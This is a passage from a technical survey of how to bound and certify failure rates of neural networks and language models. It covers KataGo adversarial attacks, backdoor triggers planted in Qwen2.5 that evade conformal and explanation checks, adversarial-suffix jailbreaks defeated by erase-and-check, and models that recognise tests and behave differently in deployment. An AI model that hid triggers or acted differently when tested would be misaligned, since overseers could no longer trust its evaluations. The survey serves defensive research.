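All the formulas above assume that the tests are independent. Suppose a test set contains 3,000 camera frames, 30 from each of 100 drives. If the frames from each drive always pass or fail together, there are effectively only 100 tests, and the bound on the failure rate rises from 0.1% to 3%. Tolerance limits weaken in the same way. The safest remedy is to count each drive as a single test, which fails if any of its frames fails.

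Conformal prediction requires only that the calibration data and the new input be exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely. Independent draws from one distribution are always exchangeable. If the calibration frames come from a few drives and the new frame comes from another, they are not exchangeable, because the calibration frames resemble one another more than they resemble the new one.

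Multi-level splitting produces dependent copies by design, and random steps have to separate them. Webb and colleagues needed more of these steps for images with more pixels. Dependence is easiest to avoid in smoothing, because the developer generates the noise and can make the draws independent.

### Repeated looks at the data

Using the results to decide when to stop testing can also invalidate a confidence level. Suppose a developer runs 3,000 tests, retrains the network if any test fails, and repeats until one version passes them all. If every version really fails on 0.1% of inputs, each has a 5% chance of passing. After 20 versions, the chance that at least one has passed is 64%, although none has improved. Allowing each version a twentieth of the 5% error probability fixes this, but requires about 6,000 tests without a failure per version. Tests of earlier versions cannot count, because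 each retrained network is a different system.

Engineers have tried to get by with fewer tests by extrapolating from the rate at which repairs reduce failures. Butler and Finelli applied such a model to a program whose failure rate per input had fallen from 98% to 0.08% after six repairs. The model predicted that reaching their target for flight control would take 23 repairs, and that finding the last bug alone would take 340,000 years.

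Repeated looks at a single version cause a similar error. According to *Time-uniform central limit theory and asymptotic confidence sequences* (2021), an ordinary confidence interval is valid only for a sample size chosen in advance. A confidence sequence is a series of intervals that, with the stated probability, all contain the true value, so a tester can stop at any time. *Drift-to-Action Controllers* (2026) constructs one by giving the nth look a share of the allowed error probability proportional to 1/n². With a look after every test and no failures in 3,000 tests, this schedule gives a bound of 0.65% instead of 0.10%. If the developer plans just ten looks and divides the error probability equally between them, the bound after 3,000 tests is 0.18%. *Time-uniform, nonparametric, nonasymptotic confidence sequences* (2018) gives more refined sequences, whose intervals shrink almost as fast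 as ordinary ones.

Other methods need similar care. Repeating the smoothing procedure until it returns a large enough distance raises the chance of a false certificate, which can reach nearly 10% after 100 attempts. For this reason, Cohen and colleagues use separate samples to pick the label and to estimate its probability. In conformal prediction, a developer who uses the calibration patients to choose between networks will tend to pick one that happens to suit those patients, so the margin will be too small. Multi-level splitting doesn't provide a confidence level, but reporting only the lowest of several estimates would still be misleading.

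### A changed operating distribution

More tests cannot correct for a difference between the test inputs and those in actual use. Suppose a camera system always fails in low sun, which accounts for 0.05% of the test distribution. There is a 22% chance that 3,000 tests will include no such input. If they include none, the developer reports a failure rate below 0.1%, which is correct for the test distribution. But in winter, low sun might account for 5% of inputs, and the failure rate would then be at least 5%.

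If the input distribution changes by a known amount, the bound on the failure rate can be adjusted to match. If no kind of input becomes more than ten times as common, the failure rate can rise at most tenfold, so a bound of 0.1% becomes 1%. Another measure of change is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to any event. The failure rate can rise by at most this distance, which weakens small bounds the most in relative terms. For example, a distance of 0.05 raises a bound of 0.1% to 5.1%.

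The same distance limits how much coverage conformal prediction can lose. *Rolling Conformal Prediction in Sequential Model Training* (2026) proves that a version for data arriving over time has coverage of at least 1 − 2α − 2D, where α is the target error and D is the average distance between the distributions of past inputs and the new one. With α = 5% and D = 2%, the guaranteed coverage is 86%. Barber, Candès and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability*, reduce the loss by giving more weight to calibration data that should resemble the new input, such as recent data. Weights equal to the ratio of an input's new probability to its old one can correct for a change completely, but *Unifying Different Theories of Conformal Prediction* (2025) shows that approximate weights give only approximate coverage. Developers have to estimate the ratio, and they have no data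 on conditions that have not yet occurred.

A smoothing certificate for one image and a deterministic certificate for a region both stay valid when the distribution of inputs changes. But the share of images that get certificates can change, so certified accuracy on a test set may not predict certified accuracy in use.

Rare-event estimates are the most sensitive to the assumed input distribution, because they depend on its least likely parts. Webb and colleagues mostly drew inputs uniformly from a region, so their estimates measure how much of the region fails rather than how often failures occur in use. Even a realistic model of the inputs can omit a rare condition. If that condition occurs once in a million inputs and always causes a failure, an estimated failure rate of one in a billion would be too low by a factor of about a thousand.

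## Searching for failures and reading the network's internals

Random tests find rare failures slowly, so developers also search for them deliberately. Some study a network's weights and internal values to judge how it would handle inputs that nobody has run. Most of these methods don't bound how wrong their results may be.

### Adversarial attacks

An adversarial attack searches a region for a counterexample, for example among all small changes to an image. A common version, projected gradient descent, tries to lower the network's margin, which is the correct label's score minus the highest score of any other label:

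1. Start at a random point in the region.
2. Calculate how the margin changes with each input.
3. Take a small step in the direction that lowers the margin fastest. If the step leaves the region, move to the nearest point inside it.
4. Repeat until the margin falls below zero or the allotted steps run out.

A successful attack refutes the property, but a failed attack leaves the region undecided. For example, take a network with one input between 0 and 1 and the property y ≥ 0:

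y = 1 − 200[ReLU(x − 0.50) − 2ReLU(x − 0.51) + ReLU(x − 0.52)]

The output is 1 everywhere except between 0.50 and 0.52, where it dips to −1. Outside the dip the slope is zero, so the attack stays where it started. A random start lands in the dip 2% of the time, and ten starts all miss it 82% of the time. A verifier would find the dip at once, because the network has only three units to split on.

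A classifier's robust accuracy is the share of test images that it labels correctly throughout the region around each one. Proofs raise the lower limit on this share, and counterexamples found by attacks reduce the upper limit. For the standard CIFAR-10 network that Ladner and colleagues list for changes of 8/255, the limits are 35.49% and 36.83%.

This gap is narrow because the developers trained the network to be easy to verify. A network trained only against attacks may have a much higher upper limit, but verifiers usually compute looser bounds for it, which leaves more images undecided. Some of its apparent advantage could come from images with counterexamples that the attacks missed.

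### A losing region in Go

Go programs play superbly on average but still fail reliably in one part of their domain. In Go, two players take turns placing stones and capture groups of enemy stones by surrounding them. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) attacked KataGo, the strongest publicly available program at the time. They trained an opponent, the adversary, on games against a frozen copy of KataGo. To plan ahead, the adversary predicted KataGo's replies by running KataGo's own network. Training started against early, weak versions of KataGo and moved to stronger ones as the adversary's win rate rose.

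The first adversary won 99.9% of games against KataGo's network without search by getting it to pass too early, which ended the game. A rule against early passing stopped this attack completely, so Wang and colleagues trained a second adversary against the patched program. The second adversary got KataGo to build a large ring of stones and then captured the ring. KataGo typically predicted a win with over 99% confidence for most of the game, often until one move before the capture.

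KataGo normally searches ahead before it moves, and the amount of search is measured in "visits". The second adversary won all 1,048 games against the patched program without search. At 4,096 visits, where KataGo is much stronger than the best human players, the adversary won 95.7% of 1,052 games. At 10 million visits, which take over an hour per move on a fast home computer, it won 72% of 50 games against the unpatched program. Yet human amateurs beat this adversary. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned the strategy from the adversary's game records and won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot.

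Many enthusiasts and professionals had used KataGo since 2019, but as far as Wang and colleagues know, none had exploited these weaknesses. Ordinary opponents probably create the positions that expose them too rarely for the weaknesses to show in the program's results.

KataGo's developers responded by starting 0.08% of its training games from ring positions. The old adversary then won none of 50 games against a new network that used only 32 visits, which gives a 95% upper bound of 5.8% on that adversary's win rate. The bound applied only to the old adversary. After further training, the adversary won 47% of 400 games against the same network at 4,096 visits.

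In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three defences. The first was training on more ring positions, as later KataGo networks had done. The second was nine rounds in which an attacker and a defender took turns training against each other. The third was a Go program built around a vision transformer, in case the weakness came from KataGo's convolutional network, which mainly combines information from neighbouring points.

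| Defence | New attack | Visits per move | Attack's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ring positions in training, December 2023 network | Tricks the program into giving away two stones | 512 | 91% |
| Ring positions in training, May 2024 network | Larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds | Final attacker from the rounds | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine rounds | Separately trained attacker, long ring | 512 | 81% |
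| Nine rounds | The same separately trained attacker | 4,096 | 4% |
| Vision transformer | Ring | 65,536 | 78% |

The program from the nine-round defence usually beat every attacker it had trained against. The separately trained attacker took less than 5% of the computing power used to train the program, but it won 81% of games at 512 visits. It won only 4% at 4,096 visits, which shows that the defence made attacks harder.

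Tseng and colleagues found that defending against any fixed attack takes little computing power, and they suggest that training against enough different attacks might make a program fully robust. In their nine rounds, finding the attacks took 18 times as much computing power as training the defence. An attack sets only a lower limit on how exploitable a program is, so even if every new attack failed, the program could still have a losing region that none of them had reached.

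### The case for heuristic arguments

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit, wants to estimate failure rates from a network's structure, without having to find an input on which the network fails. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (Christiano, Neyman and Xu, 2022) proposes basing such estimates on the presumption that two quantities are independent unless there is an argument that they are connected.

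Mathematicians already reason this way about twin primes, pairs of primes such as 11 and 13 that differ by 2. Near one million, about one number in 13.8 is prime. If n and n + 2 were independent, both would be prime about once in 191 numbers. But when n is prime it is odd, so n + 2 is odd too, which doubles its chance of being prime and raises the estimate to one in 95. However, n + 2 is also more likely than a typical odd number to be divisible by 3, which lowers the estimate to one in 127. Similar corrections for larger primes give about one in 145. This agrees well with actual counts, although nobody has proven that there are infinitely many twin primes.

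Suppose a failure in a network requires two units to be on at once, and each is on for 1% of inputs. Assuming the units are independent gives an estimated failure rate of one in 10,000. The real rate could be as high as 1% if both units respond to the same feature, or zero if they respond to opposite features. Someone who finds such a connection in the weights can correct the estimate. A heuristic estimator would be a formal procedure that takes a quantity and a set of arguments like these and returns an estimate of the quantity.

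The case for building one begins with the largely uncontroversial premise that some failures matter even though they are too rare to measure by sampling. A deployed system may process far more inputs than its developer can test, and inputs that were rare in testing may become common.

The case also holds only if searches can miss such failures. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) gives the example of a model that outputs its input's SHA-256 hash, a scrambled 256-bit code. Finding an input with a particular hash is infeasible, but estimating the probability of that hash is easy, because the output behaves as if it were random. Even if ordinary training is unlikely to produce anything as opaque as a hash function, someone could deliberately hide an equally opaque trigger in a model.

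The case for heuristic estimates also assumes that proofs about large networks will remain impractical, since practical proofs would make the estimates unnecessary. This assumption is plausible for broad claims about a large model's behaviour, but less convincing for narrow properties, where a proof about a small component may be enough.

The most uncertain premise is that a reliable estimator exists. Christiano and colleagues say their main open problem is how to formalise the valid arguments without also accepting spurious ones. For instance, someone who wanted a low failure estimate could submit only the arguments that lower it. *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (2024) adds the requirement that an estimator should not be able to predict its own errors. If it could predict that further arguments would raise its estimate on average, the estimate should already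 be higher. This would rule out some bad estimators, but it does not provide a good one.

The estimator also needs suitable heuristic arguments. The same paper describes a "no-coincidence principle", under which every mathematical expression has a heuristic argument that adequately explains it. Even if this is true, the argument for a particular network might be too long to find or check.

ARC's researchers also hope to train networks to lower the estimated failure rate. But training could lower the estimate by creating connections that the estimator overlooks. Even a good estimate remains heuristic unless someone also bounds its error.

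### Estimating rare outputs

Wu and Hilton tested four methods for estimating how often a language model would rank a particular target token highest when predicting the next token of a short text. The models had one, two or four layers. The texts came from eight artificial distributions, such as random Spanish tokens or random pieces of Python code, with every token drawn independently.

Wu and Hilton ran each model on 2³² (about 4.3 billion) random inputs per distribution to find the true token probabilities. They then picked 256 target tokens with probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000. Each estimation method could run the model only 2¹⁶ (65,536) times. Plain sampling almost never produces any of these tokens in that many runs, so it cannot distinguish between their probabilities.

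Two of the methods use importance sampling, drawing inputs from an altered distribution q that makes the target more likely. They weight each success by p(x)/q(x), where p is the original distribution. One method raises the probability of individual tokens that tend to increase the target's score. The other takes a random walk through whole inputs, changing one token at a time, so it can also find combinations of tokens that increase the score only when they appear together.

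The other two methods can give an estimate without ever seeing the target output. Quadratic Logit Decomposition works as follows:

1. Run the model on n random inputs and record its last internal vector for each.
2. Split every vector into two parts that are uncorrelated across the sample.
3. Presume that the parts are independent, and combine each first part with each second part to get n² artificial vectors.
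4. Report the share of these vectors that would produce the target.

With 65,536 inputs, this gives about 4.3 billion combinations, enough to estimate a probability near one in a billion. The last method, a simple baseline, fits a bell curve to the difference between the target's score and the highest score. It then uses the curve's tail to estimate how often the target would have the highest score.

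If the true probability is p and the estimate is q, the penalty for error is

p/q − ln(p/q) − 1

The penalty is 6.7 for an estimate ten times too low and 1.4 for one ten times too high. On average, both importance sampling methods did better than Quadratic Logit Decomposition, which did better than the best constant guess, Wu and Hilton's stand-in for plain sampling. The bell curve barely improved on the constant. Of the two importance sampling methods, the one that treats tokens separately did better on smaller models and the random walk on larger ones. Wu and Hilton think this is because larger models depend more on interactions between tokens.

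The comparison probably overstates the accuracy of all four methods. Before scoring, Wu and Hilton adjusted each method's estimates with a formula fitted to the true probabilities of the other target tokens. A developer worried about a failure too rare to measure would have no such probabilities. The reference values are also imprecise for the rarest tokens, since a token with a probability of one in a billion appears only about four times in 4.3 billion runs.

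The targets were single tokens, which a developer could filter out, whereas harmful behaviour usually involves long outputs. Wu and Hilton suggest that a second model could classify long outputs, for example by whether generated code has bugs. The estimate would then depend on the second model's classifications.

A follow-up, *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026), identifies opposite errors in the two approaches. For the rarest targets, importance sampling often underestimates the probability as zero because its search finds no input that triggers the output. The independence presumption tends to overestimate the probability, because uncorrelated parts of a model's internal vector can still be dependent, especially at extreme values. The paper also describes breaking a rare event's probability into a product over rising score levels, as multi-level splitting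 does.

### Compact proofs

Knowledge of a network's internals can also shorten a proof. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, trained 151 one-layer transformers to find the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. There are only 64⁴ possible inputs, about 16.8 million, so a network's exact accuracy can be proven by running it on all of them. The networks' average accuracy was 99.92%. With ten numbers there would be about 10¹⁸ inputs, so a proof would have to avoid running the network on every one.

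Gross and colleagues looked for one in the networks' weights. They found that a network gives each number about 3.4 times as much attention as the next smaller number, then copies the numbers in proportion to that attention. For the input 20, 20, 20, 21, the largest number gets about 53% of the attention. The direct path has a weaker influence and carries the last number straight to the output.

A proof can use this explanation to analyse parts of the network separately instead of running it on every input, but it must assume the worst case for anything the explanation leaves out. The table shows some of the 102 proof strategies, with their length measured in arithmetic operations.

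| Proof strategy | Operations | Proven accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 2⁴⁷ | 99.92% |
| Check attention, copying and direct path separately | 2²⁵ | 95.31% |
| Use more of the explanation to shorten the checks | 2²¹ | 70.2% |
| Also approximate the direct path | 2²¹ | 63.3% |
| The same, with a cruder bound on the approximation error | 2²¹ | 0.0003% |

The second proof is about 4 million times shorter than the first and loses less than 5 percentage points. The last proof guarantees correct answers on only about 57 of the 16.8 million inputs, although the networks are almost always right.

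The bounds weaken because the explanation is only approximate. It leaves many small unexplained terms, which partly cancel when the network runs, but without information about their structure, a proof must assume that they all push towards the wrong answer. Suppose there are 100 independent errors of about 0.1 each. Their sum is typically about 1, but in the worst case it is 10. If the correct answer leads by 5, the network is almost always right, but the proof still fails. Gross and colleagues found that such errors compound from one component to the next, which they see as a key obstacle to extending the method. A heuristic estimator would treat the errors as independent and use the typical sum, which gives a more realistic figure but no guarantee.

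More faithful explanations tend to give tighter bounds, so *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends using compact proofs to grade explanations of networks. The tightness of the bound measures an explanation's accuracy, and the length of the proof measures its simplicity.

### The separation theorem

A network's internals matter most when its outputs on test inputs cannot reveal a failure. Shakhovska, Izonin and Mitoulis (2026), in *Prediction certification cannot replace explanation certification*, construct two models that behave identically in every test before deployment and differently afterwards. Each model computes a score and answers "yes" if it is positive. The construction uses an extra input v, which is dormant, meaning that it is zero in all the data available before deployment. The reliable model ignores v and computes the score s(x). The compromised model computes

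s′(x) = s(x) + Wv

1. Before deployment v = 0, so s′(x) = s(x) on every test input. The models have the same accuracy, confidence and conformal coverage, however many tests the developer runs.
2. The weights differ, because the compromised model has the weight W on v.
3. After deployment, some inputs have v = 1. If W is large, the compromised model answers "yes" to them whatever the other inputs are.

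In a numerical check with W = 8, the two models made identical predictions before deployment. Once v became active, the compromised model's accuracy fell from 82.4% to 40.9%. In practice, v could be a hidden trigger phrase or a sensor channel that stays at zero until something breaks. A second theorem extends the result to inputs that are almost dormant, where the test results differ only slightly.

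The theorem covers only evidence from inputs where v is zero, so it rules out less than the paper's title suggests. Someone who suspected v could set it to 1, run the model and see the failure without looking at any weights. A verifier that covered every v from 0 to 1 would also find it. Shakhovska and colleagues conclude that a model available only through a vendor's interface cannot be certified against such failures before deployment, but this holds only if the tester is limited to the original distribution. In practice, though, nobody may know which input or phrase to try.

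The theorem also does not prove that checking a model's explanations would reveal the problem. In the construction, the model's sensitivity to v is the same at every input, so it is easy to detect. A slightly different compromised model could hide it:

s′(x) = s(x) + 2W·ReLU(v − 0.5)

This model still adds W to the score when v = 1, but at v = 0 both the added score and its slope are zero. Measuring sensitivities only on ordinary inputs would not distinguish it from the reliable model.

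Shakhovska and colleagues found a similar problem in Qwen2.5-1.5B, a language model they had fine-tuned to predict which Telegram messages people would forward widely. They planted a trigger phrase in some of the training messages from the widely forwarded class. When 20% of the messages in that class contained the phrase, adding it to other messages made the model classify 99% of them as widely forwarded, up from 39% without the planted phrase. Conformal coverage on clean messages stayed between 88% and 90%. The explanation check, which was also run on clean messages, also missed the trigger.

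A similar attack did change the explanation for a simpler linear classifier. As the attack's success rate rose from 28% to 88%, the measured drift in the explanation rose from 0.10 to 0.18. The framework's limit for drift is 0.20, so the classifier would have passed even under the strongest attack. Training on only 300 clean messages, with no attack, produced a drift of 0.33, which would have failed the check.

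## What can be certified about language models

A language model generates text one token at a time, assigning a probability to every token in its vocabulary at each step. The software running the model usually samples the next token from those probabilities. Almost any response therefore has some chance of appearing, so a claim that the model will never produce a particular response is usually false. Most certificates for language models instead bound how often a property holds, or cover a smaller component, such as a filter that screens prompts.

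### Robustness proofs for small transformers

Most language models are transformers. Verifiers can prove robustness for very small transformers that classify text instead of writing it. Shi, Zhang and colleagues developed the first such verifier in *Robustness Verification for Transformers* (2020) and applied it to sentiment analysis, judging whether a text is positive or negative. The verifier can prove that the judgement stays the same throughout a region containing every change of up to ε in the numbers that represent the input.

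Attention is the main difficulty, as it is for vision transformers. Suppose a unit takes a weighted average of two words' values, both of which are 1. The weights add up to 1, so the average is always 1. But if a verifier uses only the fact that each weight lies between 0.4 and 0.6, its bounds on the average are 0.8 and 1.2. Shi and colleagues designed much tighter bounds than interval bounds by accounting for dependencies between positions in the text.

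Even so, many verification problems remain undecided. In *Convex Bounds on the Softmax Function with Applications to Robustness Verification* (2023), four methods together certified 2,628 of 4,500 problems, or 58%, on three small attention networks that classify handwritten digits. *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement* (2026) still covers only transformers used for classification.

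None of these proofs applies to generated text. The largest vision transformer in the 2026 verification competition has 76,000 parameters, about a millionth of the 70 billion in the language model Llama 3.3. Even with better verifiers, a claim that a language model succeeds on every prompt would be trivial to refute, because prompts on which it fails are easy to construct (Chaudhary, Jain and Singh, 2024, *Certifying Knowledge Comprehension in LLMs*).

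### Bounding the probability of a bad response

*BEAVER* (Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) bounds the probability P that a model's response to one fixed prompt satisfies a given property. A program called the oracle checks whether a complete response satisfies the property. The probability of a response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the prompt and the tokens before it. P is the sum of these products over all responses that satisfy the property.

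There are far too many responses to list, so BEAVER starts with the most probable ones:

1. Begin with the empty response, which has probability 1 and is unresolved.
2. Take the most probable unresolved sequence. If it is incomplete, run the model once to get the probability of every possible next token, and add all the continuations to the unresolved list.
3. If the sequence is complete, apply the oracle and add its probability to the satisfying or the violating total.
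4. Stop when every unresolved sequence has a probability at or below a chosen tolerance, or when the budget of model runs is used up.

The lower bound on P is the satisfying total, and the upper bound is 1 minus the violating total. Both bounds hold at every step. Wadhwa and colleagues proved that no other order of exploration reaches a given tolerance in fewer model runs.

In their small example, a user asks for a command that lists the files in a directory. The oracle rejects any response containing "rm" (which deletes files), "chmod" or "/etc/passwd". With a tolerance of 0.08, BEAVER stops after eight runs:

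| Response | Probability | Result |
|---|---|---|
| ls -la | 0.30 | Satisfies |
| ls | 0.18 | Satisfies |
| echo ~ | 0.10 | Satisfies |
| rm -rf /home | 0.09 | Violates |
| Everything else | 0.33 | Unresolved |

P therefore lies between 0.58 and 0.91. A response that begins with "rm" or "chmod" is unacceptable whatever follows. The model begins with one of these words 17% of the time, so rejecting these responses at the first word lowers the upper bound to 0.83.

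Wadhwa and colleagues tested five open models with 4 to 70 billion parameters on 300 prompts per task. Each prompt combined a request from a safety benchmark with instructions designed to provoke a failure. In one task, the model completed code and the oracle searched for insecure patterns. In another, the model continued a text and the oracle was a toxicity classifier. Responses had at most 32 tokens. The table counts a prompt as risky if BEAVER proved that more than 10% of responses violate the property, and as safe if it proved that at most 10% do.

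| Model | Code: risky / safe / undecided | Toxicity: risky / safe / undecided |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 4 billion | 103 / 54 / 143 | 54 / 142 / 104 |
| Gemma 3, 12 billion | 117 / 59 / 124 | 281 / 1 / 18 |
| Qwen2.5, 14 billion | 120 / 19 / 161 | 262 / 0 / 38 |
| Qwen3, 30 billion | 97 / 57 / 146 | 93 / 74 / 133 |
| Llama 3.3, 70 billion | 155 / 25 / 120 | 279 / 1 / 20 |

BEAVER took about two minutes to verify a prompt. Its certificates are deterministic, and it can handle far larger models than any robustness verifier can because it only has to run the network, without bounding its internal values. However, each certificate covers a single prompt, and a "safe" prompt may still produce a bad response one time in ten.

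On toxicity, BEAVER certified 7.6 times as many risky prompts as a sampler that adds up the exact probabilities of the distinct responses it has drawn. That sampler is a demanding way to use samples because it needs no confidence level, and ordinary sampling would do much better. At least 68% of Gemma's responses on this task were toxic on average, so 20 samples would typically include about 14 toxic ones. The Clopper-Pearson lower limit on the failure rate would be 46%, far above the 10% threshold. Drawing those samples takes at most 640 model runs, while BEAVER used 595 on average. BEAVER's advantage is certainty about the prompt. This matters more when failures are rare, but in those cases the unresolved probability often prevents a verdict.

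Longer responses are also a problem. If each token has a probability of 0.9, a 32-token response has a probability of about 3%, but a 500-token response has one of about 10⁻²³. BEAVER could hardly ever prove a prompt with responses that long safe, because it would have to check far too many of them. It could still prove the prompt risky if violations appear in the first few words.

Wadhwa and colleagues also tested two reasoning models, which write out their reasoning before they answer. They sampled a piece of reasoning, held it fixed, and bounded the probability that the answer following it was acceptable. When the reasoning contained a secure draft of the code, the answer was still certified risky in 22% of cases for one model and 49% for the other, so reading the reasoning alone would miss these failures.

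BEAVER's bounds apply only to the weights tested, with tokens sampled from the model's unadjusted probabilities. They also depend on the oracle's accuracy. For example, if the toxicity classifier misses an insult, BEAVER counts the response as acceptable.

### A filter that resists added text

Some attacks append a string of apparent nonsense to a harmful request so that the model complies. Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues (2023), in *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting*, built a prompt filter called erase-and-check with a guarantee against such additions. It needs an ordinary filter that labels prompts as safe or harmful. To protect against up to 20 added tokens, it works as follows:

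1. Apply the ordinary filter to the whole prompt.
2. Erase the last token and apply the filter again. Repeat until 20 tokens are gone.
3. If the filter labels any of these 21 versions harmful, reject the prompt.

Suppose the ordinary filter correctly labels a harmful request, and an attacker appends 15 tokens. After 15 erasures, the filter is applied to the original request and labels it harmful. The same argument covers every suffix of up to 20 tokens, so with a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, the certified region around each such request contains about 10⁹⁰ prompts.

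The share of harmful requests with a certificate equals the ordinary filter's accuracy on those requests without suffixes. On a standard set of harmful requests, this share was 92% with the language model Llama 2 as the filter and 100% with DistilBERT, a network with about 66 million parameters that Kumar and colleagues trained for the task. Erase-and-check accepted 97% of safe prompts with Llama 2 and 98% with DistilBERT.

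The certified accuracy on harmful prompts would stay the same for longer suffixes, but the filter would reject more safe prompts. If each check of a safe prompt had an independent 0.5% chance of a false alarm, 21 checks would reject about 10% of safe prompts. A filter that rejects everything has a certified accuracy of 100%, so certified accuracy means little without the accuracy on safe prompts.

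Stronger attacks require many more checks. For a prompt of 40 tokens, including any that an attacker added, the number depends on where the additions may be:

| Up to 20 added tokens | Versions to check |
|---|---|
| At the end | 21 |
| In one block anywhere | 611 |
| Scattered anywhere | about 619 billion |

The certificate does not cover rewording. If an attacker rephrases the request and the ordinary filter misses the new version, erase-and-check may miss it too. The certificate also covers only the filter's label, not what the language model writes in response to a prompt that gets through.

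### Certificates over a distribution of prompts

If a developer can state a probability distribution over prompts, random draws from it give a statistical bound on the failure rate. Chaudhary, Jain and Singh did this for questions that require a model to combine facts from a supplied text. Their framework, first called QuaCer-C and later LLMCert-C, draws prompts from a knowledge graph. This is a network of facts in which each node is an entity, such as a disease, and each link is a relation between two entities. One of their examples starts from paracetamol overdose. Each prompt takes four steps:

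1. Pick a random path of linked entities from the starting point.
2. Write a question that names the starting point and the relations along the path, and asks for the entity at the end.
3. Supply a text about each entity on the path, add a distracting text about a related entity, and shuffle the information.
4. Run the model and compare its answer with the entity at the end of the path.

The Clopper-Pearson method then turns the number of correct answers into an interval for the model's accuracy on this distribution. A later version, *Certifying Reading Comprehension in Large Language Models* (2026), also varies the wording with synonyms.

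Other researchers have extended the approach to conversations and images. *Quantifying Risks in Multi-turn Conversation with Large Language Models* (2025) describes a graph that links harmful questions with similar meanings. Each question is chosen by a random walk through the graph, so 100 questions and five turns allow up to 10 billion sequences. The University of Washington's *How catastrophic is your LLM?* gives a certified lower bound of over 70% on the risk that DeepSeek-R1 produces a catastrophic response, for one distribution of conversations about cybercrime.

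In *Lumos*, Chaudhary, Jain and colleagues (2025) introduced a programming language for writing these distributions. They used it to generate driving scenes for Qwen-VL, a model that reads images as well as text. For scenes with a right turn in the rain, they certified with high confidence that the model responds safely at most 10% of the time.

BEAVER's results can also serve as the individual tests in a statistical estimate. The 300 code prompts were drawn at random from a larger distribution, and BEAVER certified 155 of them as risky for Llama 3.3. This gives a 95% interval of about 46% to 57% for the share of the distribution that BEAVER would certify as risky. Every certified prompt is risky, so the true share of risky prompts is at least about 46%, at that confidence level. It could be above 57%, because some of the 120 undecided prompts may also be risky.

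Like any bound from random tests, these intervals apply only to the distribution that the test prompts came from. A prompt that the generator cannot produce has no effect on them. *Understanding Understanding* (Leyton-Brown and Shoham, 2024) therefore includes a fixed set of questions in its definition of understanding a subject.

The choice of distribution matters even for the same kind of risk. Chaudhary and colleagues certified that the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 has at least a 24% chance of revealing private email information under adversarial prompts. Wadhwa and colleagues used their own prompts and certified that at least 42% of prompts are risky for each of the five models they tested, including a Qwen3 of the same size. The figures are not directly comparable because the prompts differ and the second figure counts risky prompts, not leaked addresses.

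### Forecasting rare behaviour

A developer may test a model on a few thousand prompts before it receives billions. If a million prompts each have a one-in-a-million chance of producing a dangerous response, the chance of at least one such response is 63%. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) try to forecast such risks from small tests with no failures.

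They measure each prompt's elicitation probability, the probability that the response shows the unwanted behaviour. For a specific harmful sentence, they can calculate this from the model's token probabilities without waiting for the sentence to appear. They then take the ten highest values in the test and extrapolate, using a formula from extreme value theory:

−log Q(n) = C·n^(−c)

Here Q(n) is the elicitation probability that one prompt in n exceeds, and C and c come from fitting a straight line to the ten values on suitable scales. Suppose one prompt in 100 exceeds 10⁻⁸ and one in 1,000 exceeds 10⁻⁶. The tenfold increase in n cuts the size of the exponent by a quarter, from 8 to 6. The formula predicts that the next tenfold increase will cut it by another quarter, to 4.5, and the one after that to about 3.4. Among 100,000 prompts, the worst should then have an elicitation probability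 of about 1 in 2,400.

Jones and colleagues tested this on several versions of Claude, using requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They fitted the formula to between 100 and 1,000 prompts and compared its forecasts with results from much larger sets of prompts. The baseline fits a bell curve to all the transformed probabilities instead of using only the ten highest. They report average errors on a logarithmic scale, and the table converts these errors into factors.

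| Forecast | Typical error | Baseline's typical error |
|---|---|---|
| Elicitation probability of the worst prompt | 50 times | 250 times |
| Share of prompts above a risk threshold | 6 to 7 times | 2,000 to 11,000 times |
| Chance of at least one harmful output, from 1,000 prompts | 20 times | 300 times |

Accuracy varied widely between individual forecasts. Of the forecasts from 900 prompts to 90,000, 86% were within a factor of ten of the true value. The method underestimated the worst prompt's probability 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the baseline. In a smaller experiment, Jones and colleagues sampled whole responses and counted those that contained a key ingredient or phrase. In 75% of cases, they correctly predicted whether the worst prompt would succeed more than half the time.

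These forecasts are heuristic because they have no confidence level and depend on a formula that may not hold for larger deployments. Jones and colleagues checked them for deployments up to a thousand times the size of the test, but real use may be a million times larger. They also assumed that test prompts and real prompts come from the same distribution, which would be false if attackers adapt to the model's responses.

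### When a model can recognise a test

The assumption also fails if a model behaves differently in tests than in real use. Test prompts often have features that real ones lack, such as an artificial scenario or a multiple-choice format. A model can learn during training to respond to these features, even without anything like an intention to deceive. Jones and colleagues used multiple-choice questions to test whether models would seek power or resist shutdown, but they caution that the answers might not reflect behaviour on more open-ended prompts.

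Suppose 20% of real prompts contain a sign of real use that no test prompt contains, and the model fails on every prompt that contains it. Then 3,000 tests without a failure give an upper bound of 0.1% on the failure rate for test prompts, but the failure rate in use is at least 20%. This sign works like the dormant input in the separation theorem, which was zero in all the data available before deployment.

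When a model recognises tests and behaves differently in them, its failure rate can rise more in real use than it would under most changes in the input distribution. The rise can be at most the total variation distance between test and real prompts. It is usually smaller because most differences between the prompts have little to do with failures, but it can reach that limit if the model's behaviour depends on exactly those differences.

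Using identical inputs solves part of the problem. A model's token probabilities depend only on its weights and the text it receives, so BEAVER's bound for a prompt holds whenever that exact prompt occurs. Developers can also replay recorded prompts from real users, as Jones and colleagues suggest for building test sets. This works less well for an agent that uses tools or holds a long conversation, because each of its actions affects the next input. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) notes that extending its method to several turns requires a model of how users respond. Every simulated reply may contain a clue that the situation is a test.

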